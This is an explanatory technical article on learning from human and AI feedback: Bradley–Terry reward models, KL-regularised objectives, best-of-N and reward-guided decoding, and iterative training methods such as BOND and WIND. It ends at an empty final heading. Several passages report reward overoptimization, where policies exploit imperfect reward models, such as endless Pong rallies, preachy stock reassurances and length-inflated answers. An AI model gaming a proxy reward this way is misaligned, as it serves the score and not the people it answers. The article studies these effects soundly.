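# Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback in Open Language Models: From Reward Models Used at Decoding Time to Reward Models Used in Training

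## Preference comparisons, reward models and AI feedback

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a language model using another model's judgments of which outputs are better. It is a variant of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and differs mainly in that RLHF uses people's judgments. OpenAI used RLHF in 2022 to turn GPT-3, which only continued a given text, into a model that followed instructions.

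A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The resulting model writes fluently, but predicting the next token on a web page is a different goal from answering a question well, and nobody has a formula for a good answer that a computer could optimize directly. RLHF uses human judgments instead. A person sees a prompt and two outputs and marks the better one. The prompt, together with the chosen and rejected outputs, is called a preference comparison. Developers then train a reward model on many of these comparisons. The reward model takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number, which is higher for outputs that people would be more likely to choose.

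### Why comparisons and not scores

Marks out of ten are hard to interpret because two people use such a scale differently, and the same person may use it differently a week later. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked people to compare short video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and reported that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. They also ran a test in which a program that knew the true reward supplied either comparisons or exact scores. Comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, probably because the rewards varied widely in scale and exact values were hard to predict. On the Atari games, neither kind of label was consistently better. Because no human took part, this test is evidence only about how easily a network fits each kind of label. The claim about human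 consistency rests on the researchers' experience of collecting the data.

Comparing is also easier than writing. Most people can tell which of two explanations is clearer even when they couldn't yet write the clearer one themselves. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, Lambert considers this one of the main reasons the data works so well. But a comparison carries little information. The chosen output may still be bad, only less so than the other. People also disagree. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that their labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, even after a screening test and detailed instructions.

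### The Bradley–Terry model

Turning comparisons into scores requires an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every output y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the probability of one output beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

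Chess ratings work similarly, with a gap in rating points corresponding to a probability of winning. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) derive the formula in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*. They assume that a person perceives each output's score plus random noise. If the noise follows the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the probability of choosing one output over the other is exactly the one the formula gives. The model therefore accounts for disagreement between labelers, at least as long as that disagreement behaves like noise.

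To train the reward model, developers usually take a language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust the weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison this means minimizing the loss

−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

Suppose the reward model gives the chosen output 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability of the recorded choice is σ(1) = 0.73, and the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31. Had the person picked the other output, the probability would have been 0.27 and the loss 1.31, and training would strongly raise that output's score relative to the first. If the chosen output's score is higher by 3, the loss is only 0.05, and further training on that comparison changes the scores little.

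Comparisons fix only the differences between scores, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would have given the same loss as 1.5 and 0.5. The zero point of a reward model is therefore arbitrary, and developers typically shift the scores afterwards so that a set of reference outputs averages zero. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the shift can vary from prompt to prompt without changing any predicted preference, so a score of 2 on one prompt and 1 on another does not show that the first answer is better.

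A single score also loses information. In *Lecture 8* of a course based on the same book, Lambert points out that a reward model combines helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and the labeler's own taste into one score, and that real preferences change with context and can be cyclic. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no assignment of scores can reproduce all three preferences.

### The policy and the training objective

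In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning the language model is a policy, written π(y | x): a probability distribution over outputs y given a prompt x. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens gives the probability of the whole output. The reference policy, π_ref, is the model as it stood before preference training. Developers want the trained policy to earn higher scores than the reference policy without becoming a wholly different model, and for that they need a measure of how far it has moved. The standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

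KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), summed over all outputs y.

The KL divergence of the policy from the reference policy is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows as the policy puts probability on outputs that the reference policy rarely produces. It is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. There are far too many possible outputs to sum over, so training programs estimate the divergence from outputs sampled from the policy.

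The objective of RLHF is then to find the policy that maximizes

expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the expectation runs over prompts and over outputs sampled from the policy, and β sets the price of moving away.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible outputs, with rewards of 1.5 and 0.5, and the reference policy produces each half the time. The reference policy has an expected reward of 1.0 and a KL divergence of zero. A policy that produces the better output 90% of the time has an expected reward of 1.4 and a KL divergence of 0.37 nats. Switching to this policy raises the objective from 1.0 to 1.36 when β is 0.1, but lowers it to 0.66 when β is 2.

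Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, give two reasons for the KL term. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. The second reason matters a good deal in practice because a reward model predicts people's choices imperfectly. When Stiennon and colleagues optimized harder and harder against an early reward model, labelers at first liked the summaries better and then liked them less, until higher reward model scores went with worse summaries, an effect known as overoptimization.

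### Four training methods

Four methods recur in work on open models. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example outputs, which may come from people or a stronger model. SFT normally comes first, and the resulting model is usually both the starting point and the reference policy for preference training.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) samples outputs from the policy, scores them with the reward model, and raises the probability of tokens that led to more reward than a second network, the value function, had predicted. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced PPO's distinguishing feature, a clipping rule that removes the incentive to change the policy too much in one update.

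*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which removes the value function, typically a network about as large as the policy. GRPO samples a group of outputs for each prompt, 64 in the original experiments, and makes those that score above the group's average more probable and those below it less probable.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen output relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the reference policy. In its original form, DPO trains offline on a fixed set of comparisons.

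### From simulated robots to Constitutional AI

Christiano and colleagues applied preference comparisons to simulated robots and video games rather than language. Contractors compared clips of the agent's behavior one or two seconds long, a network learned a reward from their answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trained the agent on that reward. With about 700 comparisons, agents did nearly as well on eight simulated robotics tasks as agents trained on the true reward. With 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips, a behavior for which nobody had written a reward function. A negative result that remains relevant is that the agent sometimes learned odd habits when the researchers gathered all the comparisons at the start instead of throughout training. In Pong, for example, it learned to avoid losing points but not to score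 any, which led to endless rallies.

Stiennon and colleagues brought the method to language on a narrow task, summarizing Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter policy, trained with human feedback, to human-written ones 61% of the time. The rate was 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries. Part of the gain came from length, since the policies trained with feedback wrote longer summaries, and correcting for this lowered the preference rates by about five percentage points.

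Ouyang and colleagues' InstructGPT extended the recipe to general instructions and set the order that most later work follows: SFT on human demonstrations, then a reward model, then PPO. To use labelers' time more efficiently, the team had them rank four to nine outputs at once, which yields 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt. Labelers preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. These labelers' preferences had shaped the training, but a separate group who had produced no training data favored InstructGPT at about the same rate.

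All of this took a great deal of human labor. Later in 2022, in *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic replaced part of that labor with a language model. They wrote 16 short principles about harmlessness. For each comparison, they gave the model a conversation, two candidate responses labeled (A) and (B), and one principle drawn at random, and asked which response fitted the principle better. They used the probabilities that the model assigned to the two letters as the label, so the label also recorded how close the comparison was. This produced 182,831 harmlessness comparisons. For helpfulness they kept 135,296 comparisons by people. They then trained one reward model on the mixture and ran reinforcement learning as before. They called the procedure RL from AI feedback (RLAIF). Work on open models often also uses the name for DPO on comparisons that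 a model has labeled, although DPO involves no reinforcement learning loop.

Crowdworkers rated the resulting models as more harmless than models trained on human harmlessness labels, but this comparison does not isolate the effect of replacing human labels with AI feedback. Bai and colleagues told the crowdworkers who judged the finished models to prefer responses that explained an objection over ones that dodged the question. They had collected the human labels earlier, under instructions that did not ask for this and probably rewarded dodging. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the change in instructions. Models trained for too long also showed overoptimization, becoming preachy and adding stock reassurances to their answers.

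### What "open" can mean

Developers vary widely in how much of their work they release. An open model is one whose weights anyone can download, so outsiders can run it, probe it and train it further. A fully open model also comes with its training data and its recipe, meaning the code, the settings and the order of the steps. Intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved between steps, also help outsiders.

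Outsiders can learn much more about why a model performs well when its checkpoints, data and training recipe are public than when only its final weights are. A finished model differs from its pretrained base in its SFT data, its preference comparisons, the source of the labels, the training algorithm and dozens of settings. If only the final weights are public, outsiders cannot tell which of these was responsible for a good benchmark result. With the checkpoints, they can measure the model before and after each training stage. With the data and recipe, they can repeat a stage with one thing changed, such as using human labels instead of AI labels, and see whether the model still improves.

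OpenAI published its 64,832 summary comparisons and a 1.3-billion-parameter model, which helped an outside team rebuild the summarization pipeline on Pythia, a family of open models. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) describes this work. The team reproduced the original finding that the gains grow with model size and documented more than 20 implementation details. Outsiders cannot run an equivalent check on InstructGPT or Constitutional AI because the developers did not release the weights.

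Human preference data remains the scarcest resource for training open models with feedback. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it, though NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets come closest. Collecting such data can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, and vendors' standard contracts often forbid releasing it. For these reasons, many teams outside the largest companies use AI feedback. AI-labeled comparisons are also far easier to publish and regenerate, which makes open models well suited to studying the effects of AI feedback.

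### Two uses of a reward model

Developers can use a trained reward model in two ways, whether people or AI models supplied the comparisons. They can leave the policy unchanged, sample several outputs for a prompt and return the one with the highest score, which is called best-of-N. Or they can train the policy with PPO or GRPO, using the scores as the reward. Stiennon and colleagues did both with the reward models they had trained on Reddit summaries.

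## Using a reward model only to choose among outputs

Best-of-N is the simplest way to use a reward model. If the reference policy generates four answers to a question and the reward model scores them 0.2, 1.1, −0.4 and 0.9, the user receives the second answer, which has the highest score.

Only the order of the scores affects which output is chosen. The reward model's arbitrary zero point does not change the choice, because all N outputs answer the same prompt. Doubling every score would not change it either.

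### How far best-of-N moves the policy

Best-of-N produces a different distribution of outputs than the reference policy does, so it amounts to a new policy even though no weights have changed. Two short formulas describe this new policy, assuming no two sampled outputs have the same score.

Both follow from ranks. Let F(y) be the share of the reference policy's outputs that score below y, so that an output at the 90th percentile has F = 0.9. Best-of-N returns y when y is among the N samples and the other N − 1 all score lower. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, derive how much this changes the probability of each output. Without ties, their expression reduces to

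π_N(y | x) = N · F(y)^(N−1) · π_ref(y | x).

With N = 16, the very best outputs become 16 times as likely as before, an output at the 90th percentile becomes about 3.3 times as likely, and an output at the median becomes about 2,000 times less likely.

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this multiplier over the outputs that best-of-N returns. The ranks of N random samples spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the logarithm of the highest of them averages −1/N. Hence

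KL(π_N ‖ π_ref) = log N − (N − 1)/N.

The other formula gives the probability that the returned output scores higher than one fresh sample from the reference policy. Counting the fresh sample, there are N + 1 outputs, each equally likely to have the highest score. The fresh sample scores highest with probability 1/(N + 1), so the returned output scores higher with probability N/(N + 1).

| N | KL divergence from the reference policy | Chance of outscoring a fresh sample |
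|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 nats | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 nats | 94% |
| 64 | 3.17 nats | 98% |

Going from 16 samples to 64 takes four times as much compute and moves the policy much further, but adds only four percentage points to the chance of winning. When the policy often repeats itself, as with one-word answers, samples tie and both the movement and the chance of winning are lower, and a policy that always gives the same answer doesn't move at all.

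Neither formula depends on the prompt, the policy or the quality of the reward model. A reward model that assigned every output an arbitrary number would produce the same table, but a person comparing the outputs would prefer the selected one only half the time. The 94% for N = 16 therefore applies only to the reward model's scores, and whether people would agree depends on how well the reward model predicts their choices.

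### Steering each token

Best-of-N waits until the outputs are complete. Reward-guided search uses the scores while the model is still writing. An early example for language model alignment is ARGS, which Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, built for models that were small even then. At each step the program takes the k tokens that the language model considers most likely, appends each in turn to the text so far, and has the reward model score the k results. It then adds the two judgments together:

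score of token v = language model's score for v + w · r(text so far, followed by v).

The greedy version of ARGS keeps the token with the highest total. A second version samples from the k tokens, and those with higher totals are more likely to be chosen. The weight w sets how strongly the reward model steers decoding, and at w = 0 the method is ordinary decoding.

Khanov and colleagues compared ARGS with training on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, using OPT-1.3b as the policy and OPT-350m as the reward model, both from an open model family. ARGS reached an average reward of 5.98, PPO 5.88 and DPO 5.65. These averages are limited evidence, because ARGS and PPO had both optimized the reward model that produced them, while DPO had never used it. The PPO run also used a software package's default settings. In a separate check, GPT-4 rated the ARGS answer as better than or tied with the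 PPO answer 72% of the time. The experiment shows that steering could match a modest PPO run on a small model, but it provides little evidence about how steering compares with a carefully tuned run.

The method requires k reward model evaluations for every token. With k = 10 on OPT-2.7b, generation took 1.9 times as long as greedy decoding, and the average reward rose by 6.8%. This takes less compute than best-of-10, which has to generate ten complete outputs, but only if the reward model is small.

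ARGS also makes the reward model's task harder, because the model was trained on complete answers but must score partial ones. Raising w increased the average reward up to a point, then lowered it. Khanov and colleagues suspect that a high weight favors tokens that score well immediately but make the whole text worse. One of their examples may illustrate this. Asked about winter gloves, the model without steering replied that it did not understand the question. With ARGS, it recommended leather gloves, which is more helpful, but then wrote seven consecutive sentences beginning "They are also".

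### What decoding-time use offers

The main advantage of both methods is that they don't require training the policy. In *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) point out that when preferences change, developers who use best-of-N need to update only the reward model. Developers can also use the same policy with a different reward model for each product or customer.

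Best-of-N needs only samples from the policy, so it works on models whose weights are unavailable. Schweisthal and colleagues give the example of a car manufacturer that wants to use drivers' feedback to adapt another company's model for an in-car assistant. ARGS, by contrast, needs the probabilities of individual tokens, which many commercial services do not provide.

Best-of-N also makes it easy to control how far outputs move from the reference policy. N = 1 is the reference policy, larger values move away from it by known amounts, and an operator who dislikes the results can lower N immediately. In PPO, the distance depends on β, the learning rate and the length of training, and developers have to measure it during training. Ichihara and colleagues also cite a proof that best-of-N balances win rate against KL divergence optimally, which links it to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

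### The policy must already produce good outputs

Choosing among outputs can only return an answer that the policy has sampled. If the policy answers a question correctly with probability p, the chance that at least one of N samples is correct is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For p = 0.1, 16 samples include a correct answer 81% of the time. With 64 samples, the chance is only 47% for p = 0.01 and 6% for p = 0.001. In the remaining cases, even a perfect reward model would have no correct answer to choose.

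Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, make this requirement precise under the name of coverage. They compare the reference policy with a better target policy π* and define

C = the average of π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x), over outputs y sampled from π*.

Suppose the reference policy answers correctly once in 100 attempts, and the target policy is the same policy restricted to its correct answers. Each correct answer is then 100 times as likely under the target policy, so C = 100. A larger C means worse coverage.

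Coverage matters for a second reason, which more sampling can't fix. A reward model can be accurate on typical outputs and badly wrong on rare ones. The larger C is, the more the target policy relies on outputs that are rare under the reference policy, and the more room there is for such errors. Huang and colleagues measure the reward model's error ε as the root-mean-square difference between its score and the true reward, over outputs of the reference policy. They prove that for any method that only samples and scores, there are problems on which it falls short of the target policy by at least

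¼ · √(C · ε²),

however much computation it uses. With C = 100 and an error of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, the shortfall is 0.05. This is a worst case, and a particular reward model may make its errors in harmless places.

### When a larger N lowers quality

Sampling more outputs makes best-of-n more likely to return a bad one that the reward model wrongly scores highest. Suppose one output in 1,000 is bad in this way. A test on ordinary samples would barely reveal the problem, since 99.9% of them don't have it. But best-of-n would return such an output 1.6% of the time when n is 16, 23% when n is 256, and 98% when n is 4,096.

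Huang and colleagues' bound for best-of-N contains both effects. Up to constant factors, the shortfall in true reward is at most

R · C · log(R/ε) / N + ε · √N,

where R is the largest possible reward. The part divided by N is the risk of having drawn no good output, and it shrinks with more samples. The part with √N is the risk of choosing an overrated output, and it grows. They also construct problems on which best-of-N really does get worse at this rate, so the growth is not just slack in the proof.

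Schweisthal and colleagues measured the effect of choosing among more answers in October 2026 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. They stored 512 answers to each of 1,319 test questions from three open models, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3.5-4B, and ranked them with a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model from the OpenAssistant project. As N, the number of answers to choose from, increased, the average score of the selected answer kept rising, while accuracy peaked and then fell. At N = 256, Gemma was 4.2 percentage points more accurate than with a single sample, down from a gain of 4.8 at a smaller N. Llama was 0.5 points less accurate than with a single sample, and Qwen 1.5 points less. Qwen was most accurate at N = 1, that is, without the reward model.

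With a better reward model, the 1.7-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2, best-of-256 raised the accuracy of all three models, and Gemma's by 23.7 points. Huang and colleagues also found that the result depended on the reward model when they tested the small open model Phi-3-Mini at N = 8,192. Relative to a single sample, an OpenAssistant reward model lowered its GSM8K accuracy by 5.6%, while a larger reward model, ArmoRM, raised it by 13.1%. How large N can grow before it does harm therefore depends on the reward model and on how good the policy already is.

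Noisy preference labels can make best-of-N start getting worse at a smaller N. Ichihara and colleagues cite an experiment by Dubois and colleagues (2023) in which a quarter of the labels were wrong, roughly the rate at which human labelers disagree, and best-of-N got worse beyond N = 16.

### The dispute over whether best-of-N is optimal

Huang and colleagues prove that, even with the best possible N, the shortfall of best-of-N can be of order ε^(2/3), while their lower bound is of order ε. For ε = 0.001, leaving other factors aside, that is 0.01 against 0.001. The gap arises because N has to be large enough to find good outputs but small enough to avoid overrated ones, and no single value does both well.

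Huang and colleagues propose an alternative called inference-time pessimism. It multiplies each output's probability by an amount that increases linearly with its score, and drops outputs that score below a threshold. A parameter β caps the multiplier, which limits how much an overrated output's probability can increase, however many samples the program draws. They prove that the method reaches the ideal rate when β is well chosen, and that its guarantee does not get worse as the number of samples, N, grows.

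In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (March 2026) reached a more favorable conclusion about best-of-N. They prove that it is optimal up to a logarithmic factor when N is well chosen, and that inference-time pessimism can do much worse. Block also co-wrote the earlier paper. Both papers are right because their goals and their measures of the reward model's error differ.

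Huang and colleagues aim for a high average true reward, while Sriraman and Block aim for a high win rate, the probability that the selected output is truly better than a fresh one from the reference policy, with ties counting half. Two methods can rank in opposite order on these measures. If every output of the reference policy has a true reward of 0.5, a method that always returns an output with reward 0.6 has a win rate of 100% and an average reward of 0.6. A method that returns an output with reward 1.0 nine times in ten, and one with reward 0 otherwise, has a win rate of 90% and an average reward of 0.9. The problems that make best-of-N look bad on average reward rely on rare outputs with very large rewards, which hardly affect the win rate because a narrow win counts as much as a large one.

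The measures of error differ in the same way. Squared error depends on the sizes of scores, so doubling every score changes it even though best-of-N would make the same choices. Sriraman and Block instead count how often the reward model and the true reward disagree about which of two outputs is better. Neither kind of error bounds the other, because a reward model can order every pair correctly and have a large squared error, or have a small squared error and misorder many pairs that are nearly equal in quality. Sriraman and Block also prove that a low rate of disagreement does not guarantee a good average reward, so their theorem does not contradict the earlier one.

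When an answer is either right or wrong, the two goals are the same up to a constant factor, and both papers find that well-tuned best-of-N is close to optimal. This may explain why Huang and colleagues found only modest differences in their main comparison, which used only right-or-wrong tasks. At N = 8,192, their method was more accurate than best-of-N for most combinations of task and reward model, but many of the gaps were within the margin of error, and they had not tuned N for best-of-N.

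Researchers still disagree about which goal to use for open-ended writing. Sriraman and Block argue that win rate is more natural, since reward models learn from comparisons and popular benchmarks report win rates. It is doubtful that a "true" numerical reward exists when nobody ever observes one. This argument is convincing for ordinary chat but less so where a rare answer could do serious damage, because a win rate counts a dangerous answer as one loss among many.

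The papers agree that drawing too many outputs, N, does harm. Sriraman and Block propose a simpler remedy than inference-time pessimism. Their method draws N outputs, keeps the top 1/M of them by score, and returns one of those at random. With N = 1,024 and M = 16, it picks at random from the 64 highest-scoring outputs. No output becomes much more than M times as likely as before, so drawing more samples no longer increases the risk. Someone still has to choose M, and the paper offers proofs but no experiments.

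### Choosing N

Because the scores keep rising as N grows, developers need a measure of true quality to decide where to stop, such as checked answers or human ratings on a sample of prompts. If outputs are easy to check, developers can store many per prompt, check them all, and compute the accuracy for each N.

Schweisthal and colleagues handle the harder case where only one output per prompt has a verdict. They reuse the rank multiplier N · F(y)^(N−1) to weight each verdict by how often best-of-N would have returned that output. The weight is large for outputs that rank near the top for their prompt and falls to almost nothing for middling ones. The method also predicts the missing verdicts, which reduces noise and keeps the estimate unbiased even when the predictions are poor.

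When N is large, the accuracy estimate depends mostly on a few of the checked answers. On GSM8K with N = 256, 3,973 checked answers were only as informative as about 25. Picking the N with the highest estimated accuracy is therefore risky. For Qwen with the OpenAssistant reward model, where any N above 1 did harm, this rule chose a harmful value in 73% of runs and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points on average. A more cautious rule raises N above 1 only if a lower confidence bound shows an improvement. It chose a harmful value in 14% of runs and lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. With Gemma and the Skywork reward model, where more samples helped, the cautious rule reduced the gain from 22.9 points to 20.6.

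## Why choosing at decoding time leads to training

If people prefer the answers that best-of-16 selects to ordinary samples from the same policy, that is also a reason to train the policy. The preference shows that the reward model's scores contain information that the policy does not use when it generates answers. Best-of-16 must generate and score 16 answers for every query to use this information, whereas training does the extra computation once. If a policy can learn the distribution of selected answers, developers can train it to produce such answers directly and then repeat the process from the improved policy, although each of these steps can fail.

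### What successful selection shows

Best-of-N does not change the policy's weights, so any improvement must come from the scores. The policy could already generate the better answer, but too rarely for a single sample to be reliable.

The improvement has to show up in human ratings or checked answers, because best-of-N raises the reward model's scores even if they are arbitrary. If selection makes the answers worse, as Schweisthal and colleagues found with Qwen and the OpenAssistant reward model, a developer has no reason to train on those scores.

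In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, an early open model, on 10,000 instructions and trained a reward model on human comparisons of its answers. Crowdworkers preferred the fine-tuned model's answers to those of OpenAI's Davinci003 44.3% of the time, and 50.7% of the time when the reward model selected each answer by best-of-N sampling. Dubois and colleagues take this improvement as a sign that the reward model had captured a useful signal.

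The reward model may have partly rewarded length. Answers averaged 278 characters before selection and 570 with best-of-16, and the crowdworkers tended to prefer longer ones. A policy trained on the same reward model would also learn this preference for length.

### Paying once instead of on every query

Replacing best-of-N with a single sample saves N − 1 generations per query. If training uses P prompts with n samples each, and computing the updates multiplies the cost by c, training pays for itself after

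c · P · n / (N − 1) queries.

If training uses 100,000 prompts with 16 samples each, it requires 1.6 million generations. Tripling this as a rough allowance for the updates gives the equivalent of 4.8 million. If training replaces best-of-16, each query saves 15 generations, so the savings equal the compute used for training after 320,000 queries. A service with 10,000 queries a day reaches that total in about a month.

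The result is sensitive to the assumptions. If the service used best-of-4, it would take 1.6 million queries to recover the compute spent on the same training run. With best-of-16, it would take the same number to recover the compute for five trial runs. Someone who only wants 50,000 good answers for a dataset is better off sampling and selecting. The calculation also leaves out the compute for scoring, which both approaches need, and it holds only if one output from the trained policy is as good as the best of 16 from the old one.

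Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, tested that last assumption on image generators. The study compared Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a version trained by reinforcement learning to get the objects, colors and positions in its pictures right. Compared with best-of-16, 1,000 GPU-hours of training save as much compute as they use after about 134,000 prompts.

The trained model was also somewhat more accurate. In two rounds of human checks, a single image from it was correct more often than the image a vision-language model picked from 16, by 5.5 and 6.5 percentage points. Most of the gap came from prompts that specified positions, such as one object to the left of another. On the other four-fifths of the prompts, picking from 16 did about as well as taking one sample from the trained model. These figures come from image generation with a reward that a program can check,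 so they show how to compare the two methods but do not predict the result for a language model trained on preferences.

### The selected distribution as a training target

Training can replace selection only if some training objective has the selected distribution as its solution. The RLHF objective, expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, has a solution with a simple form:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

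where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, substitute this formula into the objective, which then becomes β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is zero exactly when π equals π*.

In the earlier example with two equally likely outputs and rewards of 1.5 and 0.5, setting β to 2 makes the better output exp(1/2) ≈ 1.65 times as likely as the other. The best policy therefore produces it 62% of the time.

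Best-of-N also multiplies the reference probabilities by a factor, which without ties is N · F(y)^(N−1), where F(y) is again the share of reference outputs that score below y. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, match the two formulas. Because F^(N−1) equals exp((N − 1) · log F), best-of-N is the exact solution of the RLHF objective with

reward = log F(y) and β = 1/(N − 1).

With N = 4, β is 1/3. An output at the 90th percentile has a reward of log 0.9 = −0.11, and one at the median has a reward of log 0.5 = −0.69. The difference of 0.59, divided by β, is 1.76. Best-of-4 therefore raises the probability of the first output relative to the second by a factor of exp(1.76) = 5.8, compared with the reference policy. The direct calculation, (0.9/0.5)³, gives the same number. Sampling more outputs corresponds to a weaker KL penalty, with β falling from 1 at N = 2 to 1/15 at N = 16.

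The logarithm makes this reward most sensitive at the bottom of the ranking. Moving from the 10th percentile to the 20th adds 0.69, while moving from the 80th to the 90th adds only 0.12. Training on it therefore mainly teaches the policy to avoid poor outputs. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that the reward is harder to exploit because of this and because it depends only on ranks. This is plausible when the reward model's scores are too extreme, but using ranks doesn't help if the reward model ranks a bad output first.

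The theorem identifies the best policy but does not show that a network will reach it. Training first requires an estimate of F(y). To get one, Sessa and colleagues sample outputs from the reference policy for the same prompt and count how many score no higher than y. They then reduce the distance between the trained policy and best-of-N by combining two methods. Imitating the outputs that best-of-N selects pushes the policy to cover all of them, while reinforcement learning with log F as the reward pushes it to concentrate on outputs that best-of-N makes likely. In a test on news summaries with a T5 model and N = 8, imitation alone raised the scores more slowly. Giving the two methods equal weight brought the policy close to best-of-N by both measures of distance.

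Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, independently chose the same target and used only the reinforcement learning part, with PPO. In their method, N is a number in the objective, so aiming for best-of-100 takes no more samples than aiming for best-of-10. The extra computation over ordinary PPO is in estimating F beforehand. For a small model that wrote film reviews, estimating F from 32 samples per prompt took ten minutes on one GPU and worked nearly as well as using more samples.

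### How close ordinary RLHF comes to best-of-N

Most RLHF runs use the reward model's raw scores rather than log F, so their ideal policy generally differs from best-of-N. Two theoretical papers examine when the difference disappears.

In *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) compare best-of-N with the policy that earns the highest expected reward within a KL budget of Δ nats. They set N = exp(Δ) and prove that the two become equivalent as outputs grow longer. The proof assumes that the model draws each token independently and that an output's reward is the sum of fixed rewards for its tokens. In a toy example with three possible tokens and outputs ten tokens long, the average token frequencies under the two methods were already close at N = 3.

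Every useful language model takes its own preceding words into account. In *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (October 2026), Balasundaram and Rameshwar extended the result to models in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones. The reward must still be a sum of local parts, which suits a penalty for repetition better than a judgment of whether an argument is coherent. They proved that the KL divergence between the two policies, divided by the output's length, goes to zero. The total divergence can still grow, but more slowly than the output's length.

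In the theorem, N also grows exponentially with answer length. At a tenth of a nat per token, a 100-token answer has a budget of 10 nats, which corresponds to about 22,000 samples. The result therefore describes a setting that developers rarely use, but it helps explain why best-of-N and well-tuned reinforcement learning often trade reward against KL divergence at similar rates.

Balasundaram and Rameshwar show that, for a single draw with no ties, best-of-N and the solution with raw scores coincide exactly when the score is already the logarithm of the quantile, up to a shift and a change of scale. So the reward in the BOND theorem is essentially the only one that makes RLHF exactly equivalent to best-of-N.

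### Repeating the training

*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) points out that a single round of this training can at best match best-of-N sampling from the starting policy. Developers can exceed that limit by running another round that starts from the trained policy.

If a policy already produces the best of 4 samples from the original policy, applying best-of-4 to it gives the best of 16, and a third round gives the best of 64. Three rounds of exact training on best-of-4 would therefore reproduce best-of-64 with 12 samples per training prompt, four in each round, and the final policy would need only one sample per query. Each doubling of N adds about log 2 = 0.69 nats to the KL divergence from the original policy, so the policy moves away at a steady pace and developers can stop when they choose.

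Sessa and colleagues tested on the news summaries whether repeating the training helps. When they trained toward best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16 of the original policy, the reward leveled off, and it did so sooner with fewer samples. Repeated training with only two or four samples kept raising the reward, and gave about the same reward for a given KL divergence as training toward the original policy's best samples.

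J-BOND simplifies the method further for larger models. It draws one output from the policy and two from an "anchor", a slowly updated average of the policy's past weights, and trains the policy to imitate the better of the two anchor outputs. The policy's own output gets a reward of −log 16 if it scores below both anchor outputs, and zero otherwise. An output at the anchor's median scores below both a quarter of the time, so its average reward is −¼ · log 16 = log ½, which is the value of log F at the median. Google used J-BOND to train several open models, including Gemma 1.1.

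Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024) prove in *Faster WIND* that repeated best-of-N converges to the equilibrium of a game between two policies, each rewarded for outputs that score at least as well as the other's. If nothing keeps the policy close to the original, repetition eventually leaves only the highest-scoring outputs for each prompt, and any error in the reward model's scores for those outputs determines the result. If each round also mixes in some of the original reference policy, the process converges to a policy that is still subject to a KL penalty.

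They also propose a more efficient algorithm, WIND, which optimizes the win rate directly from two sampled answers per prompt. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds of about 20,000 prompts each, with preferences from PairRM, a model that compares two answers. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades conversations out of ten, WIND's score rose from 7.99 after the first round to 8.20 after the third. Over the same rounds, the score fell from 7.86 to 7.78 for a variant of J-BOND and from 8.03 to 7.91 for SPPO, another iterative method. The differences are small, but they show that another round does not always improve the model.

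### How trained policies compare with best-of-N

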